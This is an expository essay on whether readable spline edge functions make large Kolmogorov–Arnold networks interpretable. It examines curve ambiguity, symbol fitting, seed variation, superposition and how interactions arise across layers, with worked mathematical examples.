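# Whether readable edge functions make a large Kolmogorov–Arnold network understandable

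## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the claim that they can be read

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network in which each connection has its own learned function of one variable and the nodes only add the results. In the standard kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection has a single number and each node applies a fixed nonlinear function. Because each learned function in a KAN has only one variable, anyone with access to the trained network can plot every one of them as a curve and look at it.

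Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) in *KAN* as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The design is inspired by and named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be written using only addition and functions of one variable. Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs beat MLPs on both accuracy and interpretability, meaning how well a person can understand what a trained network does.

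Neural networks are hard to interpret because nobody designs their inner workings. Training adjusts a network's numbers until its outputs are good, and the people who ran the training usually cannot say how the network gets from input to output. Being able to see the curves in a KAN may help with a small network, which has only a handful, but it may not be enough to understand what the curves do together in a large one, which can have millions.

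### An MLP layer and a KAN layer

Both kinds of network work in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In an MLP, a node multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through a fixed function σ:

$$x_{l+1,j} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{l,j,i}\,x_{l,i} + b_{l,j}\Big)$$

Here l numbers the layers, i runs over the nodes of the earlier layer, and j is one node of the later layer. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training changes the weights w and the constants b, but not σ. A node together with its σ is called a neuron.

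A KAN layer looks like this instead:

$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_i \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

Each φ is an edge function, the learned one-variable function on one connection. The node only sums the values it receives. A hidden node is a node of this kind that lies between the network's inputs and outputs.

Liu and colleagues use exp(sin(πx) + y²) as a running example. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can compute it with three edge functions. The first computes sin(πx), the second computes y², a single hidden node adds the results, and the third edge function applies the exponential to the sum. For x = 0.5 and y = 1, the first two edge functions each give 1, their sum is 2, and the output is e², or about 7.39.

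The shape of a network is the list of its layer widths, so this one, with two inputs, one hidden node and one output, has shape [2,1,1]. Every node connects to every node in the next layer, so a layer of width n_l and a next layer of width n_{l+1} have n_l × n_{l+1} edge functions between them. A [2,5,1] network therefore has 10 + 5 = 15 edge functions. A [1000,1000,1000,1] network, which is not wide by the standards of current AI, has 2,001,000. Looking at the plot of each one for ten seconds would take about 232 days without a break.

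The edge functions themselves are splines, smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end. In full, an edge function is

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,b(x) + w_s \sum_i c_i B_i(x), \qquad b(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where b is a fixed, gently bending curve and each B_i is a fixed bump that is zero outside a few neighbouring intervals. Training sets the coefficients c_i, and changing one of them bends the curve only near its own bump. The grid size G is the number of intervals, and it limits how intricate the curve can be. With the usual cubic pieces a spline has G + 3 coefficients. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment of the architecture, count about 11 numbers per connection at grid size 5, once they include the extra terms.

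| | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| On each connection | one learned number | one learned one-variable function |
| At each node | a sum, then a fixed nonlinear function | a sum |
| Connections at shape [2,5,1] | 15 | 15 |
| Learned numbers per connection (grid size 5) | 1 | about 11 |

### What Liu and colleagues claimed

According to the first abstract of the KAN paper, KANs outperform MLPs "in terms of accuracy and interpretability", with no limit on the kind or size of task. Gunnar_Zarncke (2024) reproduced that abstract on 1 May 2024 in *KAN*, a link post on the forum LessWrong. The revised abstract adds the qualifier "on small-scale AI + Science tasks". The revised paper also ends by advising readers to try KANs when interpretability or accuracy matters and slow training does not, "at least for small-scale AI + Science problems".

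In the body of the paper, Liu and colleagues add another condition, writing that pruned KANs are "much more interpretable than non-pruned ones". Pruning removes the nodes or edges that contribute little. In the running example, it reduces a [2,5,1] network with 15 edge functions to a [2,1,1] network with three. Their claim therefore concerns small networks after simplification, and they did not hold that plots alone make a network readable.

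Their best scientific example comes from knot theory. A knot, for a mathematician, is a closed loop in space, and its signature is a whole number that stays the same however one deforms the loop. Liu and colleagues trained a [17,1,14] KAN to predict the signature from 17 other properties of the knot, and it was right 81.6% of the time. They drew each edge function darker the larger its typical output, and could see at a glance that the signature depended mostly on one property, the real part of the meridional translation, and slightly on two others. Google DeepMind had earlier found that three such quantities matter by training an MLP of about 300,000 parameters, which reached 78%, and then running attribution methods on it. (An outside laboratory later got 80% from an MLP with only 60 parameters, so the small size is no special achievement of KANs.)

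This network has 31 edge functions and one hidden node. All 17 inputs affect the answer through a single sum, so a reader can tell from the 17 incoming curves how each input raises or lowers that sum, regardless of the other inputs. Understanding the individual functions therefore comes close to understanding the whole network, but this is not guaranteed with more hidden nodes and layers.

Ziming Liu, the paper's first author, gave the idea a more general form in a blog essay, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. He writes that an MLP combines simple "atoms" in complicated ways, and its abilities emerge from all its neurons working together, whereas a KAN combines complicated atoms in simple ways. He connects the MLP with holism and the KAN with reductionism, the practice of explaining a thing by taking it apart, and argues that KANs suit science because most science is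 reductionist. His example is Hooke's law, F = kx, in which a spring's force is its stiffness times its extension. It is unclear how to write this product into a ReLU network, but a [2,2,1] KAN can compute it with squares, since kx = ((k+x)² − k² − x²)/2. If both quantities are positive, a [2,1,1] KAN can compute it with logarithms, as exp(log k + log x).

In this essay, Liu writes that "we hope" pruning will make the graph of connections simple, and with it the combinations. Nothing in the architecture ensures this. An unpruned KAN has exactly as many connections as an MLP of the same shape, so before pruning, or if pruning fails, both its atoms and its combinations are complicated.

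Some readers doubted that the architecture was new. A commenter under Gunnar_Zarncke's post who had reviewed the paper called KANs MLPs with splines as activation functions. Hou and colleagues make a similar argument in more detail: a spline is a weighted sum of fixed functions, and an MLP is also built from fixed functions and weighted sums. Liu's essay answers arguments of this kind with the point that a human being and a cup are both made of atoms but differ in most ways that matter. For readability, this seems right up to a point, because eleven related numbers are easier to take in as one curve than as eleven scattered weights. But the benefit comes from the grouping, which helps only if the groups are few enough, or orderly enough, for a person to keep in mind together.

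### How others have put the claim since

As the claim spread, people tended to leave out its limits. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (Somvanshi, Javed and colleagues, 2024) lists "High interpretability" among the main features of the original KAN and several variants, as if it were a design property like the type of curve. It does mention, however, that interpretability is difficult to maintain in high-dimensional settings.

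Hou and colleagues are much more critical, though mainly of performance. In their compiled comparisons, KANs scored 77.88% on computer vision tasks against 85.88% for MLPs, and fell slightly behind on text and tabular data. KANs clearly won only on symbolic regression, which means recovering mathematical formulas from data, with a typical error of 0.0012 against 0.0074. Hou and colleagues do not deny that KANs can be easier to understand, but they say this advantage is most authentic in symbolic regression, where the learned curves often match operations a mathematician would recognise. KANs are therefore most readable on the same task where they clearly outperform MLPs, and both results may occur because the data came from a short formula. If so, a readable KAN trained on physics equations is weak evidence that a KAN trained on text would be readable.

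In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings. They place KANs among the methods that build interpretability into a model from the start. They credit KANs with an "explicitly compositional and thus more interpretable structure" and with the possibility of extracting formulas, but note that nobody has convincingly shown the approach at the scale of large language models, the networks behind chatbots. They say that built-in methods in general make models easier to analyse without making the computation completely or immediately understandable. They also warn that features, the properties of the input that a network represents and uses, remain "units of analysis rather than complete explanations", whether researchers extract them afterwards or design for them. The same seems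 true of edge functions, because a list of them leaves out how they act on one another.

### What can stand between the parts and the whole

The vocabulary for this problem comes mostly from work on MLPs and language models. A feature can be as simple as whether the current word is inside quotation marks, and researchers have found individual neurons that track this. In the easy case, each neuron or node represents one feature, so its value has one meaning.

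A neuron or node is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, such as French text and chemical formulas, so a high value has no single meaning. One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or nodes.

Suppose a network must track three features with two nodes. It can give each feature a direction in the plane of the two node values, with 120 degrees between any two: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). A later layer checks for a feature by measuring how far the current point lies along its direction. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU gives the right answer by setting the negative readings to zero. If the first two are present together, their readings are only ½ each, because they partly cancel. Superposition causes this interference, which is tolerable when the features seldom occur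 together. The first node's value changes with all three features, so the node is polysemantic.

Attempts to prevent superposition by constraining individual parts of a network can fail. Barez and colleagues describe SoLU, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete so that a few dominate. With SoLU, more neurons each represented a single concept. But the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, which a later rescaling step could amplify again, so superposition remained but was harder to see. KANs constrain the network's edges instead, so the SoLU result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that simple edge functions prevent a node from representing many features at once.

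Inputs interact when their joint effect on the output can't be written as a sum of one-input functions. In Hooke's law, for example, a spring's stiffness k and its extension x interact to determine the force. Stretching a stiff spring by another centimetre adds more force than stretching a soft one by the same amount from the same starting point, whereas any formula of the form g(k) + h(x) would add the same force in both cases. A single KAN layer computes only such sums, so interactions in a KAN can arise only from composing layers.

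The last obstacle is distributed computation, in which many small contributions produce a result that none of them explains alone. If a thousand edge functions each contribute a thousandth of a decision, each plot may look like a nearly flat line that a reader would skip.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

Understanding a network can mean different things. Zachary Lipton's 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* names two of them. Decomposability means that each part of the model has an intelligible description. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole computation in reasonable time. Understanding can also mean being able to predict what the network will do on new inputs and to change its behaviour on purpose.

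Plotting each edge function makes a network decomposable, or mostly so, because the plot shows exactly what the function does to the number it receives. If nobody knows what that number represents, though, the plot is only partly intelligible. A network as small as [2,1,1] is also simulatable, as the three-step calculation of 7.39 above shows, but one with two million edge functions is not, however clear each plot is. Prediction and control depend on more than size. An engineer might steer a huge network reliably using a good summary, or fail to steer a small one after misreading a single curve, and only a trial can show which will happen.

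Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the opposite lesson about reductionism from the one in Liu's essay. They call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism": people know every weight and understand each part, but still do not understand the system. This is already true of MLPs, where each weight simply multiplies its input by a number. KANs also have intelligible parts, but each part can represent a more complex function. A ReLU network needs many neurons to approximate a sine wave, and no single weight shows the wave, while a KAN can hold it on one edge where a reader will recognise it.

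Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression. On their view, understanding a set of observations means having a shorter account from which one could reproduce them or predict new ones, as the equation of a pendulum replaces a long table of its positions. A complete set of plots fails this test for a large KAN because it contains the same information as the coefficients and is no shorter. Compression would have to come from pruning, replacing curves with formulas, or finding groups of edges that perform a single task together.

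A short explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the network performs. To show that it does, researchers must change parts of the network and check whether the predicted effects follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps match the model's.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows that knowing the formula a KAN computes is not enough to know how it computes it. Relativity combines two velocities as (u+v)/(1+uv), in units of the speed of light. A KAN built by hand from multiplications and a division needed five layers for this formula, but pruning found one with two. Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a trick known to physicists, which is to transform each velocity into a quantity called rapidity, add the rapidities, and transform back. Describing the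 smaller network in terms of division would therefore misdescribe every step, even though it would give the correct outputs. The rapidity account is better, but it needs only one hidden node and the pruned network in their results has two, so it explains the network's depth but not the second node's purpose. Liu and colleagues remark that such compact networks "may make interpretability subtle", because they squeeze information into a smaller space than people find comfortable.

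All of this assumes that an intelligible account exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call that assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class"; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture, give no argument for its truth, and leave the complexity class undefined. It would fail if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which no amount of effort or translation could make clear to a person. Edge-function plots do not rule that out, because the curve on an edge may be a plain parabola even when no human has a concept for the quantity being squared.

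## What the plot of one edge function shows

The plot of an edge function shows everything the network computes on that connection. If the function is sin(πx), for example, the curve shows that an input of 0.5 gives an output of 1. Most other pictures of a network's internals show estimates, such as how much each input mattered. An MLP has no comparable plot because it doesn't learn curves.

The plot is only informative over the range of inputs the edge received in training. A spline covers a limited interval, and Liu and colleagues update each edge's grid during training to cover the values arriving there. A little beyond the grid, all the bumps B_i are zero, so only the fixed curve w_b·b(x) remains, whatever shape the function has inside the grid.

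Even inside the grid, part of a curve may not be based on any data. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025) met this problem in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, a mathematical study of how fast KANs learn from data. Where few or no values fell into a grid interval, fitting could produce huge coefficients there without raising the training error. One coefficient would have reached 7,680 if they had not imposed a limit of about 10. A plot would correctly show the resulting spike as part of the network, but the spike would not reflect any pattern in the data. It therefore helps if the plot also marks where the training values fell.

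### Axes with and without names

In the first layer, the horizontal axis of each plot is one of the network's inputs. Dorigo Jones, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *The Wrath of KAN*, trained a KAN to imitate simulations of a radio signal from hydrogen in the early universe. One version has seven inputs, such as the efficiency of star formation, and 44 nodes in its first hidden layer, so the first layer has 7 × 44 = 308 curves. An astronomer knows what each curve's horizontal axis means. The next layer has 44 × 44 = 1,936 curves, and their horizontal axes are values of hidden nodes. Dorigo Jones and colleagues plotted and interpreted the first layer, which they call more interpretable than the later ones.

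In deeper layers, the horizontal axis of an edge function's plot is a sum of earlier curves. In the running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), the horizontal axis of the exponential runs from −1 to 2 if x and y lie between −1 and 1. The value 1 on that axis can come from x = 0.5 and y = 0, or from x = 0 and y = 1, and the plot of the exponential does not distinguish the two. Here a reader can name the axis by looking up the two curves that feed it. If 1,000 curves feed a node, a name built this way has 1,000 terms, and one layer later each term contains 1,000 more. A useful name has to be shorter, and someone has to find it by interpreting the node.

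The vertical axis of a first-layer plot has no name either, because it measures a contribution to a hidden node. Whether a rising curve raises the network's output depends on the curves in later layers. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) gives an example from a modified KAN that can choose formulas for its edges during training. The network predicts the output of a power plant, which falls in warm weather. Along one path, a falling temperature curve feeds a rising output curve, so warmer air lowers the prediction. If both curves rose, warmer air would raise it. This path accounts for 0.92 megawatts of a predicted fall of 6.25 megawatts over four degrees, and the rest comes from other paths.

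### Different curves, same outputs

Many different sets of curves can compute the same function. *Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran et al., 2026) points out that the theorem behind KANs does not single out one of them.

The simplest freedom is a vertical shift. If two edges lead into the same node, adding a constant c to the first curve and subtracting c from the second leaves the node's value unchanged, since (φ₁ + c) + (φ₂ − c) = φ₁ + φ₂, so nothing else in the network changes. With c = 1, the curves in the running example become sin(πx) + 1 and y² − 1. The parabola was positive or zero everywhere, but it is now negative or zero between −1 and 1.

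Such shifts can mislead a reader who judges importance by size. In the shaded diagrams of Liu and colleagues, adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another would make both look dark, although neither would have more influence than before. Their training method discourages such shifts by penalising large outputs, but a KAN trained without the penalty lacks this protection.

One can also rescale a node. If every curve leading into it is multiplied by a, its value becomes a times as large, and each outgoing function g(u) can undo this by becoming g(u/a). With a = −1, the hidden node in the running example holds −sin(πx) − y² and the last edge function becomes exp(−u). For x = 0.5 and y = 1 the node's value is −2 and the output is e², or about 7.39, as before. But the sine and the parabola now appear upside down. (In a standard KAN this flip is exact over the grid, because b(−u) = b(u)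 − u and a spline can supply the straight line. For most other values of a, the spline has to approximate the stretched b.)

MLPs have a smaller version of this freedom. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. A KAN allows more because it can also reshape the next function. For instance, if only one curve leads into a hidden node, the network can compute x⁶ as (x²)³ or (x³)², so the first edge can be a parabola or a cubic. If two hidden nodes both pass their values on unchanged to the same output, one can add any curve h(x) to the x edge of one and subtract it from the x edge of the other, which works like the vertical shift with a curve in place of the constant.

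### Three ways to multiply

Multiplication shows how different the alternatives can be. Two of them appeared earlier, in the discussion of Hooke's law, and Liu and colleagues use a third when they build KANs by hand:

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2}{2}, \qquad xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}, \qquad xy = e^{\log x + \log y}$$

All three are easy to check. Since (x+y)² = x² + 2xy + y², subtracting x² and y² leaves 2xy, and half of that is xy. Subtracting (x−y)² = x² − 2xy + y² from (x+y)² leaves 4xy, and a quarter of that is xy. The logarithms work when both inputs are positive, because e^(log x + log y) = e^(log x) · e^(log y) = xy.

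| Version | Curves into the hidden nodes | Curves out of them | Hidden values for x = 3, y = 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the sum | two lines, two parabolas | a parabola and a line | 5 and 13 | 25/2 − 13/2 = 6 |
| Difference of squares | four lines | two parabolas, one upside down | 5 and 1 | 25/4 − 1/4 = 6 |
| Logarithms | two logarithms | an exponential | about 1.792 | e^1.792 ≈ 6 |

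KANs can learn more than one of these patterns. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply and pruned it, and the resulting network used the square of the sum. Another KAN, which they trained to divide positive numbers, used logarithms, computing x/y as exp(log x − log y).

The difference of squares also belongs to a continuous family. For every a other than 0,

$$xy = \frac{(ax + y/a)^2 - (ax - y/a)^2}{4}$$

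The two squares expand to a²x² + 2xy + y²/a² and a²x² − 2xy + y²/a². Their difference is 4xy, whatever a is. With a = 2 and the same inputs, the hidden values are 7 and 5, and (49 − 25)/4 is again 6.

All members of this family have straight lines going in and parabolas coming out, so their plots look much alike. But the hidden node that holds x + y when a = 1 holds 2x + y/2 when a = 2. The ratio of its incoming slopes changes from 1 to 4, which a change of units can't explain, because rescaling a node multiplies both slopes by the same number.

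Training for accuracy alone does not favour any one value of a. *KANs need curvature* (2026) makes the general point that if only predictive accuracy matters, the inner functions can take any shape as long as their composition fits the data. It proposes a penalty on curvature, which favours smooth curves. A penalty can narrow the choice of a too. For example, if x and y have the same typical size, a penalty on the size of the curves would favour a = 1 within this family, because a + 1/a is smallest at that value for positive a. But that value would be a result of the penalty, so it would not teach a reader anything about multiplication.

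### Does the ambiguity matter?

A defender of edge plots can reply that shifts and scales are harmless conventions, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. One can remove them by centring each curve on zero and fixing the combined size of the curves that enter a node. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that for a single hidden node this leaves only the choice of sign, if at least two incoming curves are not constant and the outgoing curve always rises or always falls. The running example meets these conditions, so any [2,1,1] KAN that also meets them and computes the same function must contain a sine and a parabola, up to shift and scale. This result strongly supports reading small KANs.

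It does not extend to multiplication in general, because no shift or stretch turns a parabola into a logarithm. Liu, Chatzi and Lai do not settle when the curves are unique in networks with two or more hidden nodes. The family above shows that fixing shift and scale is not enough to make them unique in such networks.

The defender can still say that any one correct reading is enough. This seems right if the aim is to explain one trained network. That network contains only one set of curves, so a reader who sees two logarithms and an exponential knows how it multiplies. It doesn't matter that another network multiplies differently.

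But the reader has to identify the right method, because the methods behave differently when someone changes a part. Both versions with squares have a hidden node that holds x + y and an outgoing edge function that is a parabola. For x = 3 and y = 2, removing the other hidden node gives 12.5 in the square-of-the-sum version and 6.25 in the difference-of-squares version. A reader who knows only that the network multiplies can't predict either result.

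The reply is weakest when the aim is to learn about the world. Two logarithms in a KAN trained on spring data would not show that stiffness and extension act through their logarithms, because a KAN with no logarithms could give the same outputs. Both networks would compute the product of stiffness and extension, and a reader has to combine several plots to find it.

### Giving a curve a name

Calling a curve "a sine" or "a parabola" is a further step, which the plot does not settle. Liu and colleagues do it by choosing a known function f and fitting

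$$y \approx c\,f(ax+b)+d$$

where x and y are now the numbers entering and leaving the edge. The four constants allow for shifts and scales, but they also make f very flexible. With a small a, the fit uses only a short stretch of f and magnifies it, and short stretches of many smooth functions look alike.

For example, the cosine 200 − 200·cos(0.1x) has the required form, and between −1 and 1 it differs from x² by at most 0.00083, less than a thousandth of the parabola's height. A bell curve or a hyperbolic cosine can approximate the parabola in the same way. The choice of name matters outside the interval, because at x = 30 the parabola gives 900 and the cosine formula about 398.

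The constants may be ambiguous even when f is right. For an exponential, c·exp(ax+b) is the same as (c·e^b)·exp(ax), so a change in b can be offset by a change in c. If two named curves lead into one node, only the sum of their constants d affects the node's value.

The knot study shows how little a formula's appearance can reveal. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had found a short expression, λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²), that predicts a knot's signature with 83.1% accuracy. Its three symbols stand for geometric quantities of the knot. Liu and colleagues got another formula by automatically naming the curves of a [3,2,1] KAN. It is 84.0% accurate and agrees almost perfectly with the short one, with an r² of 0.997, but it is a nested combination of exponentials, a sine, a tangent, an arctangent and a cube. The team recovered something like the short expression only after assuming that the answer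 was a ratio of two polynomials.

The share of edge functions that match a standard formula depends on how many functions the formula may combine and how much error is allowed. Bagrow and Bongard tried to fit the edge functions of ordinary KANs trained on the power plant data with sums of standard functions. When they allowed one function per edge and an error of 1% of the curve's typical variation, the median share of matched edges was zero. With three functions and an error of 10%, it was 74.5%. A match also doesn't prove that the edge learned the formula in training. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), six candidate functions cover 93–97% of the top 50 trained edges, but also about 63% of random, untrained ones.

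### Whether another training run gives the same curves

Training starts from random numbers determined by a number called the seed. If different seeds gave nearly the same curves, the ambiguity would matter less in practice. To check this, one would first have to match up the hidden nodes. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) shows that reordering them leaves a KAN's function unchanged, as in an MLP, so the third node of one network may correspond to the seventh of another. One would also have to remove differences of shift, scale and sign before comparing the curves.

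There seems to be no published figure for how closely edge functions agree across seeds. Some studies vary the seed but measure other things. For instance, *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) examines how the seed affects predictive performance.

Indirect evidence suggests that curves can differ a good deal between seeds. *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) reports that in KANs trained on images of handwritten digits, several edge functions kept the main shape they had before training. The study used the same seed for every amount of training data, so it does not measure how curves vary between seeds, but a curve that keeps its random starting shape presumably depends partly on the seed. Bagrow and Bongard also tested whether splines would learn the curve 1/x when a KAN was trained on sin(x)/x.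 The splines in their modified KAN matched it almost exactly with three of five seeds, and those in an ordinary KAN never did.

Seeds can even change which relationship a network finds. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to find any dependence among six variables. With seed 0 it found a real relationship among the first three variables, and with seed 2024 it found another real one between the fourth and fifth. On the knot data, 200 networks trained with 100 seeds and two penalty strengths fell into three groups, each with its own relation. This is some evidence of consistency, but Liu and colleagues do not report how similar the curves were within a group.

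More data would not necessarily help. Liu, Chatzi and Lai show that a KAN's predictions can approach the true function as the data grow without its curves converging, because successive fits may keep switching between a curve and its mirror image. Normalising the sign would fix that case, but not the ambiguity in multiplication.

Dorigo Jones and colleagues trained their astronomy network 20 times. They say that the learned curves can change between trials, which may prevent linking the curves directly to physical equations, but they do not measure how much the curves change. The rough order of the inputs' importance was more stable. In all 20 trials, the curves for star formation efficiency and two other inputs were larger and more varied than the rest, and earlier work had also found that these three inputs affect the signal most.

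## How composed edge functions produce interactions

A KAN with a single layer has no hidden nodes, so every curve runs from a named input straight to the output:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\phi_1(x_1)+\phi_2(x_2)+\dots+\phi_n(x_n)$$

In such a network, each plot shows the full effect of its input. If φ₁ is 3 higher at x₁ = 2 than at x₁ = 1, then moving x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the output, whatever the other inputs are. Statisticians call this form a generalized additive model and have used it since the 1980s, partly because people can check it one curve at a time.

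However, a one-layer KAN cannot represent interactions. The standard test for them is the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_k, which measures how the slope of f in x_i changes as x_k changes. In the sum above, the slope in x₁ is φ₁′(x₁), which does not depend on x₂, so the mixed derivative is zero everywhere. *Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Dynamics* (2026) uses this fact to prove that certain functions have no exact additive form.

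A version of the test with finite steps needs only four outputs:

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

For a function f of two inputs, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) is zero if f is a sum of one-input functions. For Hooke's law, kx, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses a non-zero result of this kind to detect interactions between features.

### What a second layer adds

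In a two-layer KAN with one output, let s_j be the value of hidden node j, and let Φ_j be the edge function that leads from that node to the output:

$$f=\sum_j \Phi_j(s_j),\qquad s_j=\sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i)$$

By the chain rule, the slope of f in x_i is the sum over j of Φ_j′(s_j)·φ_ji′(x_i). Another input x_k can change this slope only by changing the hidden sums, and it changes s_j at the rate φ_jk′(x_k). Differentiating again therefore gives, for i ≠ k,

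$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_k}=\sum_j \Phi_j''(s_j)\,\phi_{ji}'(x_i)\,\phi_{jk}'(x_k)$$

Each hidden node contributes one term. This term multiplies the slopes of the two curves that carry x_i and x_k into the node by Φ_j″, the curvature of the curve that leaves it. If either incoming curve is flat at the current input, or the outgoing curve is straight there, the node adds nothing to the interaction.

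The running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), has one hidden node, so its sum has one term:

$$e^{s}\cdot \pi\cos(\pi x)\cdot 2y$$

At x = 0 and y = 1, the hidden node's value is 1 and the interaction is e · π · 2, or about 17.1. At x = 0.5, the interaction is zero for every y because the sine curve is flat at its peak. No single plot shows the interaction, so a reader has to multiply one number from each of the three, and the result changes from point to point.

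With several hidden nodes, the terms from different nodes can have opposite signs and cancel. An interaction in the output therefore depends on a combination of edges, and finding one strongly interacting node is not enough to show that the output has the interaction.

The formula for an MLP is almost the same. For a network with one hidden layer and outgoing weights v_j, the mixed derivative is the sum over j of v_j·σ″(z_j)·w_ji·w_jk, where z_j is the total entering neuron j. The slopes are fixed weights, and all the curvature comes from the activation function σ. A ReLU is straight except at its corner, so interactions in a ReLU network arise where a neuron switches on or off, and only the finite-step test detects them. In both architectures, a reader has to add up contributions from all the hidden nodes, though a KAN can make this easier by needing fewer nodes.

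A third layer makes the accounting harder. If t is the value of a node in the second hidden layer and Ψ is the edge function that leaves it, the node's contribution to the interaction is

$$\Psi''(t)\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial x_k}+\Psi'(t)\,\frac{\partial^2 t}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_k}$$

The left-hand term is a new interaction created by the curvature of Ψ. The right-hand term is an interaction that earlier layers had already produced, scaled by the slope of Ψ. The two terms can cancel. For example, if t = exp(x + y) and Ψ is the natural logarithm, the node has an interaction of exp(x + y), but the output is x + y, which has none. An interaction found inside a deep KAN may therefore not survive to the output.

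The same calculus applies to interactions among more than two inputs. For three inputs, the two-layer formula multiplies three incoming slopes by the third derivative of Φ_j. The third derivative of a parabola is zero, so a two-layer KAN whose outgoing curves are all parabolas can produce interactions only between pairs of inputs. An exponential has non-zero derivatives of every order, so it can produce interactions among all the inputs that reach its node.

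### The same inner plots, with and without an interaction

A small example shows how much depends on the combination. Take a [2,2,1] KAN whose hidden nodes hold x + y and x − y. Its first-layer plots are four straight lines, three rising and one falling. Now give it two different sets of outgoing curves:

$$\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2=xy$$

$$\tfrac12(x+y)^2+\tfrac12(x-y)^2=x^2+y^2$$

The product network is the difference-of-squares version described earlier, which gives 6 for x = 3 and y = 2. The other network gives 25/2 + 1/2 = 13 from the same hidden values, 5 and 1.

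The incoming slopes at the x + y node are 1 and 1, and those at the x − y node are 1 and −1. In the product network, the outgoing curvatures are ½ and −½, so the mixed derivative is

$$\tfrac12\cdot1\cdot1+\left(-\tfrac12\right)\cdot1\cdot(-1)=1$$

In the other network, both curvatures are 1:

$$1\cdot1\cdot1+1\cdot1\cdot(-1)=0$$

The function xy is pure interaction, in the sense that x has no effect when y = 0 and its effect reverses when y changes sign. The function x² + y² has no interaction, and a one-layer KAN could compute it with two parabolas. Yet the two [2,2,1] networks that compute these functions have identical first layers, and in both of them each hidden node feeds a parabola. The networks differ only in the height of the parabolas and in whether one of them is upside down.

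In the sum-of-squares network, the x + y node produces an interaction of 1 and the x − y node produces an interaction of −1, so the two cancel. Someone who studied only the x + y node would correctly find that it makes x and y interact, but would be wrong to conclude that the network does. The cancellation is exact only if the outgoing curves have equal coefficients. If the curves are a(x + y)² and b(x − y)², the interaction is 2(a − b), so with a = 0.5 and b = 0.45 an interaction of 0.1 remains. Few people could see that from two plots that look nearly the same.

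Inner curves can be even less informative than this. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!*, point out that Kolmogorov's theorem uses the same inner functions to represent every continuous function of a given number of inputs. Only the outer functions change, so studying the whole first layer of such a network would reveal nothing about its task. KANs in practice are not built this way, since the theorem's inner curves are fractal-like and training a KAN adapts both layers to the data. But nothing guarantees that a trained first layer reveals much about the output.

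### Counting the combinations

For small networks a reader can work through the combinations by hand. Their number grows much faster than the number of plots. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* uses KAN layers that are 384 nodes wide, with 384 × 384 = 147,456 edge functions each. If two such layers follow one another directly, they connect three successive layers of nodes and have 294,912 edge functions between them. The number of two-edge paths is

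$$384^3=56{,}623{,}104$$

At ten seconds each, looking at the plots would take about 34 days, and looking at the paths about 18 years. (In the language model, other operations that mix information between words come between the KAN layers, so following its computation would be harder still.)

The 384 inputs form 73,536 pairs, and each pair can interact in each of the 384 outputs, which makes about 28 million possible interactions. By the formula above, each interaction is a sum of 384 terms. A computer can evaluate these sums quickly for a given input vector, but the result is a table of 28 million numbers for that vector alone, and a person still has to find a shorter description.

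Replacing the curves with named functions does not stop the growth. If k active edges enter every node, a formula written out in full contains k occurrences of input variables after one layer, k² after two, and k^L after L layers. With k = 10 and L = 3, as in a [10,10,10,1] network with every edge active, the formula contains 1,000 occurrences, while the network has only 210 edge functions. The formula's count is higher because it repeats each hidden node's expression wherever a later node uses it.

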